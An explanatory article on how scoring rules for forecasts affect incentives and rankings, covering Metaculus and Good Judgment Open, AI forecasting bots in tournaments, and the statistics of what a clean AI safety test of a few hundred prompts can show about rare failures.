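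VUS-PR is also the main measure that TSB-AD, a recent benchmark, recommends. Lyu's results support that choice, but they come from a single-author preprint that used six fairly simple reference detectors. On another dataset, the best of 41 random runs scored well under VUS-PR in 25% of series. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, checked 37 measures against nine desirable properties, such as a preference for earlier alarms, and found that none had them all. They proposed a new measure that has all nine, but some of those properties may matter much more than others to a particular user.

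### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should depend on what the user can do with a forecast. Suppose a grid operator needs two hours to prepare for a solar storm and can keep reserves ready for twelve hours after an alarm. An alarm helps if the storm begins between two and twelve hours later. A tolerance of twelve hours either way would also credit alarms that came after the storm began.

The scorer should fix the tolerance before seeing any results, since trying many tolerances and reporting the best gives some of the same advantage as reporting the best of many runs. Each alarm should count for at most one event, and the scorer should report unmatched alarms as false. Otherwise, with a tolerance of three days either way, a forecaster could catch every event by raising an alarm every six days.

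If forecasters give probabilities, the question itself should include the timing tolerance. For example, "Will influenza peak in weeks 3 to 5?" allows a week either side of week 4, and the Brier or log score then remains proper.

Testing the rule on forecasts with known timing errors also shows how lenient it is. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) shifts a forecast further and further from the event to find when a forecast of no event scores better. If a forecast that is three days late still scores better than a forecast of no event, the rule is too lenient for the grid operator.

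Finally, the scorer should report results at several tolerances and score a random forecaster at each one. Suppose there are three events in every 30-day month, far enough apart that their tolerance periods don't overlap. An alarm at a random hour falls within w hours of an event with probability 3(2w + 1)/720. The last column shows (score − random score)/(perfect score − random score), a correction described in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). The results for the forecaster being tested are invented.

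| Tolerance either way | Forecaster's alarms that count as hits | Random alarms that count as hits | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 24 hours | 65% | 20% | 56% |
| 48 hours | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 72 hours | 75% | 60% | 37% |

The hit rate keeps rising with the tolerance, but beyond 24 hours the hit rate expected by luck rises faster. The forecaster is therefore most useful to people who can act on a warning that is off by up to a day, and of little use to those who need the time to within six hours, even if its 72-hour hit rate looks good.

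## Scoring a probability that changes while the question is open

When a forecaster revises her probability while a question is open, the scorer can use her first prediction, her last, the one in effect at a set time (which gives the spot score), the average over time, or her best at any time.

Metaculus uses a time-averaged score and illustrates it with its Baseline score. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is

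Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is a rescaled log score. A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. Each halving of p costs 100 points, so someone who gave the actual outcome 25% scores −100. Metaculus only accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which keeps scores between −897 and +99.9.

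In Metaculus's example, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster starts on day 2 and keeps her day 3 prediction on day 4.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | None | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

Real scores on the site use exact times, so a prediction that stands for an hour counts for 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

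The next table shows what the same forecaster would get under other rules, and what would have happened if the question had resolved No.

| Rule | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction (40%) | −32 | +26 |
| Spot score at the end of day 3 (70%) | +49 | −74 |
| Last prediction (80%) | +68 | −132 |
| Average over all five days | +27 | −51 |
| Average over the four days with a prediction | +33 | −63 |
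| Best prediction | +68 | +26 |

If only the first prediction counts, forecasters have no reason to follow the news afterwards. A spot score compares everyone at the same moment, when they have had access to roughly the same news, but it ignores their forecasts at other times. The time average rewards forecasters for being right early and for updating promptly.

### Why the best prediction can't be the score

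The forecaster's best prediction earns her a positive score whether the answer is Yes or No. Anyone can get a perfect score under this rule without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose a forecaster is scored on her best prediction, and on every question she predicts 0% on Monday and 100% on Tuesday. One of the two will be exactly right whether or not the event happens, so she gets a perfect score every time and no expert can beat her. With Metaculus's limits, she would predict 0.1% and 99.9% and always score +99.9.

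Banning extreme predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone who has predicted both above and below 50% gets a positive Baseline score for her best prediction. This is the any-time rule applied to predictions, because another guess can raise her best score but never lower it. A commentator who predicts a crash one month and a boom the next, and later quotes only the correct prediction, is scoring himself this way.

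### How early closing rewards exaggeration

Time averages have a less obvious flaw that depends on when the question closes. A fixed-date question stays open until its date. An any-time question usually closes as soon as the event happens, so it can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end of the period.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an event happens halfway through a question's scheduled period and closes the question. If it doesn't happen then, it no longer can, so the forecaster reports 0% for the second half and gets a perfect log score of 0 for it. What probability p should she report in the first half?

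Suppose the scorer averages only over the time the question was open. If the event happens, the first half is all there is, and she scores ln p. If it doesn't, the first half is only half of the average, and she scores ½ ln(1 − p). Her expected score is

½ ln p + ½ × ½ ln(1 − p) = ½ ln p + ¼ ln(1 − p).

At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

1/(2p) − 1/(4(1 − p)) = 0, so 2(1 − p) = p, and p = ⅔.

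She believes 50% but does best by reporting 67%.

Now suppose that the scorer counts the time after an early closing as zero and still divides by the full scheduled length. The first half then makes up half of the average whatever happens, and her expected score is

½ × ½ ln p + ½ × ½ ln(1 − p) = ¼ [ln p + ln(1 − p)].

The derivative is zero when 1/p = 1/(1 − p), which gives p = ½, her honest belief.

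More generally, suppose that the event has a probability q of happening after a fraction f of the scheduled time and can't happen later. With an average over open time, the early prediction gets full weight if the answer is Yes but only a weight of f if it is No. For any strictly proper score, including Brier and log scores, the best early report is

p = q / (q + (1 − q)f).

| Honest probability | Best report if the event would come halfway through | A tenth of the way through | After one week of a year |
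|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 98% |

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, identified this flaw in Good Judgment Open and other sites that run on Cultivate Labs software. In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. The best early report is 74%. For an event with a 1% chance of closing a two-year question after one day, they give the best report as 99.86%. The formula gives about 88%, so they seem to have entered 1% as 1, but even 88% is far above the actual 1% chance.

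The incentive is weaker if the event could happen at any of several times. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening at noon on each of four days, if it hasn't happened already. Each morning the forecaster reports the chance that it will happen by the end of day 4.

| Day | Honest report | Best report with an average over open time | Best report if only the last prediction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
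| 1 | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 68% | 100% |
| 3 | 44% | 48% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last column shows that early closing spoils last-prediction scores even more. On each of the first three days, her prediction will be her last only if the event happens that day, so she risks nothing by reporting 100%.

If the answer can only become No early, the incentive is reversed. For example, if the question is whether a prime minister will stay in office until December, a forecaster does best by reporting too low a probability at first, because a resignation would close the question early.

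It is hard to tell how much this affects real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021, where the crowd's early probabilities looked too high. A single question is weak evidence, since the crowd may just have misjudged Thai politics. Sempere and Lawsen don't think people exaggerated deliberately, but forecasters who treat their scores as feedback could learn to exaggerate without noticing.

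### Counting the remaining time as zero

Metaculus scores the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero, and calls this score truncation. Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same remedy but use "truncate" in the opposite sense, advising sites not to "truncate the participation rate".

To see why it works in general, suppose that a question opens at time 0, should close at T and actually closes at τ. The score is then

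(1/T) ∫₀^τ S(pₜ, y) dt,

where pₜ is the prediction standing at time t, y is the outcome and S is a proper score. If the question is still open at time t, the prediction standing then has the same weight whether the answer turns out to be Yes or No. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question whose weight the scorer has set in advance. The forecaster's best report on each of these questions is her honest probability. An average over open time divides by τ instead of T, so an early Yes increases the weight of every prediction made before it.

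Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing their job immediately. If Alex passes, they still have a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. An honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. Someone trying to game the score might report 99% this week.

| Expected Baseline score | Honest: 24%, then 5% | Exaggerated: 99%, then 5% |
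|---|---|---|
| Average over open time | +36 | +68 |
| Remaining time counted as zero | +56 | +48 |

The exaggerated forecast nearly doubles the expected score when scores are averaged over the time the question is open. A report of about 93% would do even better, scoring roughly +70.

With score truncation, people can get very few points for being right. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens one week into a year-long question, their Baseline score of +85 shrinks to less than +2. Sempere and Lawsen report that this surprised new Metaculus users often enough for the site to add an explanation to its FAQ.

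The effect of counting days without a prediction as zero also depends on the scale. A forecaster who says 50% gets a Baseline score of 0, and an honest forecaster never expects to do worse than that, so she gains by starting early. A Brier penalty of 0 is the best possible score, so if a site counted days without a prediction as 0, people could get it by never forecasting. Sites that use Brier scores can avoid this by subtracting the crowd's penalty, so that 0 means as good as the crowd.

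### Forecasters who want their points soon

Even with score truncation, a forecaster may care more about points she could get next month than points she would get in five years. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a site that also ran on Cultivate Labs software, commenting on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He noted that he would earn a lot of points if the question resolved Yes, but that it could resolve No only years later, when he probably wouldn't care.

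Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out what such a forecaster should report. Let q be the total probability of the event and a the probability that it happens early. If points from an early Yes are worth 1 + r times as much to her as points at the end, her best report under the Brier score is (q + ar)/(1 + ar), which is higher than q whenever a and r are above zero.

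Hoga and Lehmann looked for this exaggeration on Metaculus. They compared 775 questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 that could resolve Yes early but not No. When forecasters gave a probability of 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time in fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time in the others. Different forecasters might choose different kinds of questions, so they also compared predictions by the same 202 forecasters and adjusted for topic, and the gap remained. For events that happened 70% of the time, forecasters gave about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could come early.

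The pattern is clear, but it may arise because people expect things to happen sooner than they do, rather than because they are impatient. In the model, impatience explains going from 70% to 79% only if forecasters value an early point at least 61% more than a late one. That seems a lot when half the predictions in the data were for less than four months ahead.

Hoga and Lehmann doubt that such a bias explains the gap, because forecasters' probabilities were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. This makes a general preference for answering Yes unlikely. But someone who expects change too soon would make both errors, so the result doesn't distinguish that bias from impatience.

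Of the remedies they discuss, they prefer asking about a fixed date and giving no rewards until then. Raising the rewards for late outcomes would require knowing how impatient each forecaster is. Removing rewards would take away a reason to be accurate, and forecasters would still care about their reputations. Correcting the forecasts afterwards would require knowing how much people had exaggerated.

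### Current rules on forecasting sites

| | Metaculus | Good Judgment Open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic score | Log score | Brier score |
| Unit of time | Exact moment | Day |
| Comparison with others | Peer score: average difference from the other forecasters' log scores, times 100 | Difference from the crowd's median Brier score |
| Time before the first prediction | Counts as 0 | Left out of the Brier average, but lowers the participation rate |
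| Time after an early resolution | Counts as 0 | No adjustment in the published rules |

Good Judgment Open ranks people by a relative score. It subtracts the crowd's median daily Brier score from the forecaster's average over the same days, then multiplies the difference by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had a prediction standing. If she had one on n of D days, the rate is n/D, so her score is the sum of the daily differences divided by D. When a question resolves Yes early, D is smaller and each early prediction counts for more, so the incentive to exaggerate appears to remain.

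Good Judgment Open generally closes questions about whether an event will happen "before" or "by" a date as soon as the event happens, but keeps questions about the situation "as of" a date open until that date. Forecasters can't withdraw a prediction, which stops them from escaping a bad score once the answer becomes obvious.

Metaculus calls the share of a question's life during which a forecaster had a prediction standing "coverage". Someone who starts halfway through has 50% coverage. Metaculus's older tournament formula multiplied a function of the score by coverage. Since March 2024, it has added up Peer scores instead, and a late start lowers the total because the time before the first prediction counts as zero in the time average.

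Coverage alone doesn't show that a forecaster did any thinking, because she could copy the crowd. Suppose two people give probabilities of 20% and 80%. However the question resolves, one gets a Baseline score of −132 and the other +68, an average of −32. Someone who copies their mean forecast of 50% scores 0, which is better than their average score, without knowing anything about the question.

Metaculus hides the crowd's prediction at the start of many tournament questions so that forecasters can't copy it. A bot that relies on copying has to guess during this period, and Metaculus expects a bot that guesses 50% to score poorly against good forecasters. Some questions also give the hidden period extra weight in the coverage calculation. If that weight is 50%, someone who misses the hidden period can't get more than 50% coverage, even if that period was only a tenth of the time the question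 was open. Metaculus normally takes spot scores when it reveals the crowd's prediction, so they measure forecasts made before anyone could copy it.

Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ* describes another comparison with the crowd. Players gain points if their predictions were closer to the outcome than the crowd's were at the time, and lose points if they were further away.

Researchers testing AI systems face the same choice. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents past news one day at a time and let them revise forecasts on 330 questions about early 2026. The main score uses each agent's latest prediction. This can hide a failure to update, because an agent that never revises is scored on its first forecast. In early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models predicted on the first day and then only advanced the simulation until the researchers prompted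 them to keep updating.

Goel and colleagues also define a time-weighted score, which divides by the number of days until each question resolved. That would normally reward exaggeration, but it doesn't here because the agents can see the resolution date from the start and so know the weights. If the resolution date depended on when the event happened, it could be a clue to the answer.

### Which of the 2021 problems remain

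Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, about the early-closing problem. The company already knew about it and had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted against changing the score. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper score.

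They also described several other problems, some of which Metaculus has since reduced.

| Problem in 2021 | Current position |
|---|---|
| Early closing rewarded exaggeration on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. | Good Judgment Open's published rules show no fix. Metaculus already avoided the problem in 2021. |
| Forecasters could gain points by copying the crowd. | Metaculus's hidden periods help, but people can still copy once it reveals the crowd's prediction. |
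| Prizes for the top few places rewarded risky predictions. | Metaculus now divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, if the total is positive. It calls this "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. |
| Forecasters could improve an average score by choosing easy questions. | Metaculus's tournaments and Good Judgment Open's challenges add up relative scores and give 0 for skipped questions. Good Judgment Open still shows average Brier scores on profiles, where the problem remains. |
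| Forecasters had a reason to keep useful information to themselves. | This remains. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so helping one forecaster lowers the scores of others. |

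## How the scoring rule changes the ranking of forecasters

Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves Yes. Ada says 70% throughout. Ben makes no prediction for five days and then says 95%. Cleo says 50% for five days, then 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 97%. Here are their Baseline scores, on the Metaculus scale where 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100:

| Rule | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Order |
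|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten days, with missing days as 0 | 49 | 46 | 32 | Ada, Ben, Cleo |
| Last prediction | 49 | 93 | 96 | Cleo, Ben, Ada |
| Average over days with a prediction | 49 | 93 | 32 | Ben, Ada, Cleo |

Scoring the last prediction reverses the ranking from the ten-day average, and each of the three forecasters comes first under one of the rules. If the question had resolved No, Ada would have come first under all the rules, because she never went above 70%. We can therefore learn very little from one question about who the best forecaster is. Scoring many questions averages out the luck but doesn't remove the differences between the rules.

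### What each rule rewards

Scoring the last prediction favours people who forecast when there is little left to find out. On questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 over all times, which is 37% worse. A forecaster with an all-times score of 0.11 would have beaten the community over all times, but would seem to have done worse if compared with its score at resolution.

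A leaderboard that ignores days without a prediction favors forecasters who join late, because events are usually easier to predict as they get closer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. On such a leaderboard, a regular forecaster who joins 60 days before the end could look as good as a superforecaster who answered 300 days before it. The scorer can avoid this by comparing only forecasts made equally far ahead.

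A time average that counts missing days as zero rewards early judgement, but it also rewards forecasters for returning to update. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely to come on any day. One forecaster says 20% at the start and never returns. Another starts at 30%, which is too high, but lowers her forecast steadily to zero over the year. If the event doesn't happen, the first has an average Brier penalty of 0.040 and the second has 0.030. The second forecaster's expected penalty, which includes the chance that the event happens, is also slightly lower, at 0.089 against 0.096. A simple script could have made her updates, because they depended only on the date and not on any news.

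Whether this should count as skill depends on what the ranking is for. The updater's forecast is closer to the true chance for the last two-thirds of the year, so someone who looks up a forecast on a random day should usually prefer it. An employer who wants an answer to a new question tomorrow should prefer the person who said 20%, because her first judgement was better. If she failed to update only because nobody paid her to, the employer can pay her to do it.

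Comparing different questions can make updating look harmful. Across 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions, the community's Brier score tended to be worse when its forecast had moved more in the second half of the time the question was open (a correlation of 0.26). Surprising news probably explains this, since it makes earlier forecasts look bad and also causes large revisions. To test whether updating helps, researchers have to compare forecasters who updated more with those who updated less on the same questions.

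A raw average also rewards people for choosing easy questions. Someone who knows the exact odds of events with a 60% chance still expects a Brier penalty of 0.24, while someone who copies a bookmaker's 95% on near-certain events expects about 0.05. Relative scores such as Metaculus's Peer score remove most of this advantage, but they depend on who else is forecasting, so a forecaster can raise her score by picking questions that attract few good competitors.

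Short contests favour people who exaggerate. Suppose ten unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. An honest forecaster says 80% each time, and an exaggerator says 99%. The exaggerator gets the better Brier score if at most one event fails to happen, which has a 38% chance. With 100 such events, the exaggerator's chance of winning is below 1%. Counting how often someone finished near the top of short contests is therefore a poor way to find good forecasters, even if each contest used a proper score.

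### AI leaderboards scored at a single moment

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments for AI forecasters, called FutureEval, in which updating hardly matters. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Each question was open to the bots for only 90 minutes, and Metaculus used a spot score taken at the close. Ten human "Pros", chosen by Metaculus for their strong records, forecast 99 of the same questions, with three days for each.

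Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of the Pros. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed by 20.03. This means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the Pros did in 2026, compared with 18% lower a year earlier.

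Counting wins would make the Pros' lead look much clearer. They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. If the teams were equally good and the questions unrelated, the Pros would win that many questions less than 1% of the time. But counting wins is a bad rule because a forecaster can exploit it by being slightly more extreme than her opponent. If the opponent correctly says 80%, saying 81% wins four times out of five.

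Metaculus ranks individual bots by their total score, so answering more questions can move a good bot up. These were the top ten in the full tournament:

| Rank by total | Bot | Questions answered | Average score | Rank by average among these ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.90 | 1 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.25 | 3 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 296 | 16.87 | 4 |
| 4 | manticAI | 293 | 16.01 | 6 |
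| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.26 | 2 |
| 6 | cassi | 289 | 14.16 | 7 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 297 | 13.48 | 9 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 246 | 16.03 | 5 |
| 9 | mmBot | 290 | 13.16 | 10 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 270 | 13.89 | 8 |

Two other bots had average scores good enough for the top five but ranked 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 questions. Metaculus uses total scores partly because such a bot may have been lucky on a few questions.

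The same choice affects how the bots compare with people. On the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten Pros had a higher total than every bot, but by average score Preseen-Chestnut would have come fifth, ahead of six of the Pros. It answered only 71 of the questions, and the 95% interval for its average runs from 11 to 35, so this is weak evidence that it was better than any of those six. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which may have raised their individual scores.

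Adding up relative scores helps only forecasters who are better than average. On Metaculus' leaderboard for the first quarter of 2025, which ranks entrants by total spot score, 27 of the 45 totals were negative, so a bot that never answered a question would have finished 19th with a score of zero.

### The first Metaculus Cup won by an AI

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Cup lasts four months and is mainly a contest for people, although bots may enter. When Metaculus announced the series, it said that time-averaged scores would decide the forecasting prize, and Hindustan Times describes the winners as those who were "closest for longest". A bot that checks the news continuously could therefore have gained points that it would not have gained in a FutureEval tournament.

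As a rough calculation, suppose a question is open for 30 days, and news on a random day changes the correct probability from 50% to 90%. On the scale Metaculus uses to compare the bot team with the Pros, a forecaster loses an expected 1.2 points for each day they delay reacting. Someone who checks once a week reacts 3.5 days late on average, while a bot that checks daily reacts half a day late. If their judgement were otherwise identical, the bot would finish about 3.7 points ahead on the question, almost three times the Pros' lead in spring 2026. Many questions have no such news, so the average advantage is probably smaller.

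Some direct evidence supports this explanation. In 2025, the British start-up Mantic's bot came eighth out of 549 in the Cup. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports a warning from Ben Wilson, a Metaculus engineer, that bots had an unfair advantage because the contest also rewarded coverage. A bot could do well by updating constantly even if it was less accurate than its human rivals. People have little reason to match that effort, since the prize pool is only $5,000.

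Bots can also keep monitoring sources without tiring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from Telling the Future, reports that one entrant, Preseen, another AI forecasting company, had an agent that watched Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Its author works with Preseen but still considers these Cup results closer to exhibition matches than strict tests.

Participation gives bots another advantage. *FutureEval*'s organisers also entered simple bots of their own in the Cup, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) compares their ranks among all entrants with their ranks among people who answered more than 75% of the questions:

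| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots' ranks are the same in both columns, so everyone who beat them had answered most of the questions. In spring 2026, the bot finished in the top 3% but was below the middle of the group that took part fully. These figures concern whether forecasters answered questions at all, and don't show how much anyone gained by updating their forecasts.

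The best evidence against the updating explanation is that bots also do well when updating can't help much. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bot team came close to the Pros with only 90 minutes per question. Liang's bot was also leading an AI-only Metaculus competition when it won the Cup. Normal FutureEval tournaments don't require updating (Metaculus, 2026), so if that competition was one of them, the bot must have had some other strength, at least relative to other bots.

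A contest for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten may offer a better test. The blog's *Open Thread 419* reports that bots placed 9th and 11th out of 2,975 mostly human participants. Its *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* describes ranking participants by a single snapshot of their forecasts on 17 January, with no credit for later updates. If the earlier contest used the same rule, constant updating can't explain how well those bots did.

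Updating probably accounts for some of the AI winner's points, but it is unlikely to be the main reason AIs are near the top. Luck may explain more about who came first, since each Cup has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that only two people and two bots from the final top ten of the spring 2026 Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and that Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to about 40th. Even a win that didn't depend on luck would not have shown that AIs had overtaken the world's best forecasters, because the human entrants aren't necessarily the best.

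Rescoring the summer Cup using only the forecasts in place at one early moment on each question would show how much the ranking depends on later updates. If Liang's bot stayed near the top, later updates would explain little of its lead.

### How to compare forecasters fairly

1. **Use the same questions.** Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from those it was about to give the bots. It also chose the ten bots for the team by their scores on the other 198 questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. If some forecasters skip questions, the scorer should show both totals and averages, along with the number answered.

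2. **Compare forecasts at the same moments.** The scorer should choose several moments beforehand, such as one day, one week and one month after the question opens, and hide the crowd's forecast until the first has passed. Metaculus has already compared people and bots on Cup questions in this way. According to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, it copied 27 of the 42 questions from an early 2025 Cup into the bot tournament and scored both groups just before revealing the community forecast. To test judgement rather than diligence, the scorer should ask everyone for a new forecast at each moment, so that nobody is judged on an old one.

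3. **Show several rules side by side.** A spot score from early in the question's life measures early judgement, and a time average adds the benefit of updating. To separate the two, the scorer can carry each person's prediction at the first common moment forward to the end and compare the result with her actual time average. Here are the results for the three forecasters from day 6, when Ben made his first prediction:

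| | Day 6 prediction carried forward | Actual average for days 6–10 | Gain from updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Ben | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| Cleo | 26 | 65 | +38 |

4. **Measure how much the order changes.** Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of forecasters and d is the difference between a forecaster's two ranks. It is 1 if two rules give the same order and −1 if they give opposite orders, as with Ada, Ben and Cleo under the ten-day average and the last prediction. For the ten bots ranked by total and by average, the squared differences add up to 34, so the correlation is 1 − 204/990 = 0.79. The scorer should also split the questions randomly into two halves and compare the rankings that one rule gives for each half. If the halves agree less closely than the two rules do, luck is a bigger problem than the choice of rule.

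5. **Put intervals on the ranks.** From 99 questions, the scorer draws 99 at random, allowing repeats, and ranks everyone again. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of a forecaster's ranks gives her interval. If questions from the same week tend to depend on the same news, the scorer should draw whole weeks instead. Published intervals on scores already suggest how wide the intervals on ranks might be. If the errors in their averages are independent, GreeneiBot2's higher average gives only about a 58% chance that it is really better than Preseen-Atlas.

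6. **Collect enough questions.** The interval for the Pros' lead of 1.25 points extended 3.62 points either way. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a lead of that size would need about 830 questions before the interval excluded zero. At fifty questions each, that is about seventeen Cups, or more than five years at three a year, and the bots would have changed many times by then. A scorer who wants an answer sooner needs to ask many more questions at once.

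## What one passed safety test says about a whole deployment

A few hundred prompts are too few to rule out rare failures in an AI system, just as fifty questions are too few to rank forecasters reliably. Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such models process billions of queries a day after release.

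Suppose a system fails on any one use with probability p, and the uses are independent. It gets through N uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is the any-time rule applied to failures, so the chance can only rise as people use the system more.

### A clean test of 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system's failure rate is p, it answers all of them safely with probability (1 − p)^520. That probability is 5% when p is 0.57%, which is about one failure in 174 requests. A system with a higher failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time, so 0.57% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures.

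For n clean prompts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

An upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate still allows about 570 failures in 100,000 uses. The next table shows how systems with different failure rates would perform on the test and in deployment.

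| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 520 prompts | Expected failures in 100,000 uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 0.1 | 10% |

A system that fails on average once in 100,000 uses will almost certainly pass a single safety test, but it will probably fail at least once in its first 100,000 uses.

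Testing alone can show that a failure during deployment is unlikely only if the test is much larger than the deployment. For the chance of any failure in N uses to be at most 5%, the chance of failure per use, p, must be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58N test prompts with no failures, or 58 for every use of the system.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

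In a single-author preprint, Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and mostly old. The paper adds a way to work out, before a test, what a clean result would justify.

Suppose someone thinks a system's failure rate is either p or half of p. Kaur uses a half because developers' safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

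[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, the result is 0.77. Someone who began with a 50% belief in the higher rate should lower it only to 44%. Here are the results for other rates, again starting from 50%:

| Rates compared | Belief in the higher rate after a clean test | After one failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49.3% | 66% |
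| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 49.9% | 67% |

A clean result is strong evidence about common harms, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But if a harm is very rare, the better and the worse system would both almost certainly pass, so the result hardly distinguishes them.

Kaur also calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. In the first row, though, even one failure lowers the belief in the higher rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of the harm, and no number of clean answers can disprove that.

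The same formula gives the number of clean prompts that a tester needs:

| What a clean test should achieve | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Let a system with this rate pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
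| Cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a system is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should ask for a hundredfold cut in those odds.

Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, no test within that limit can even halve the odds, even if it finds no failures. A million independent trials would lower this threshold to about 1.4 in a million, and OpenAI has already analysed about 1.3 million conversations in work on forecasting misbehaviour.

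### Eight existing test suites

Kaur checked eight widely used test suites against these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough for a 95% chance of catching a system with a 1% failure rate. The largest has 2,100, so none has a 95% chance of catching a system with a 0.1% failure rate. Such a system would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time.

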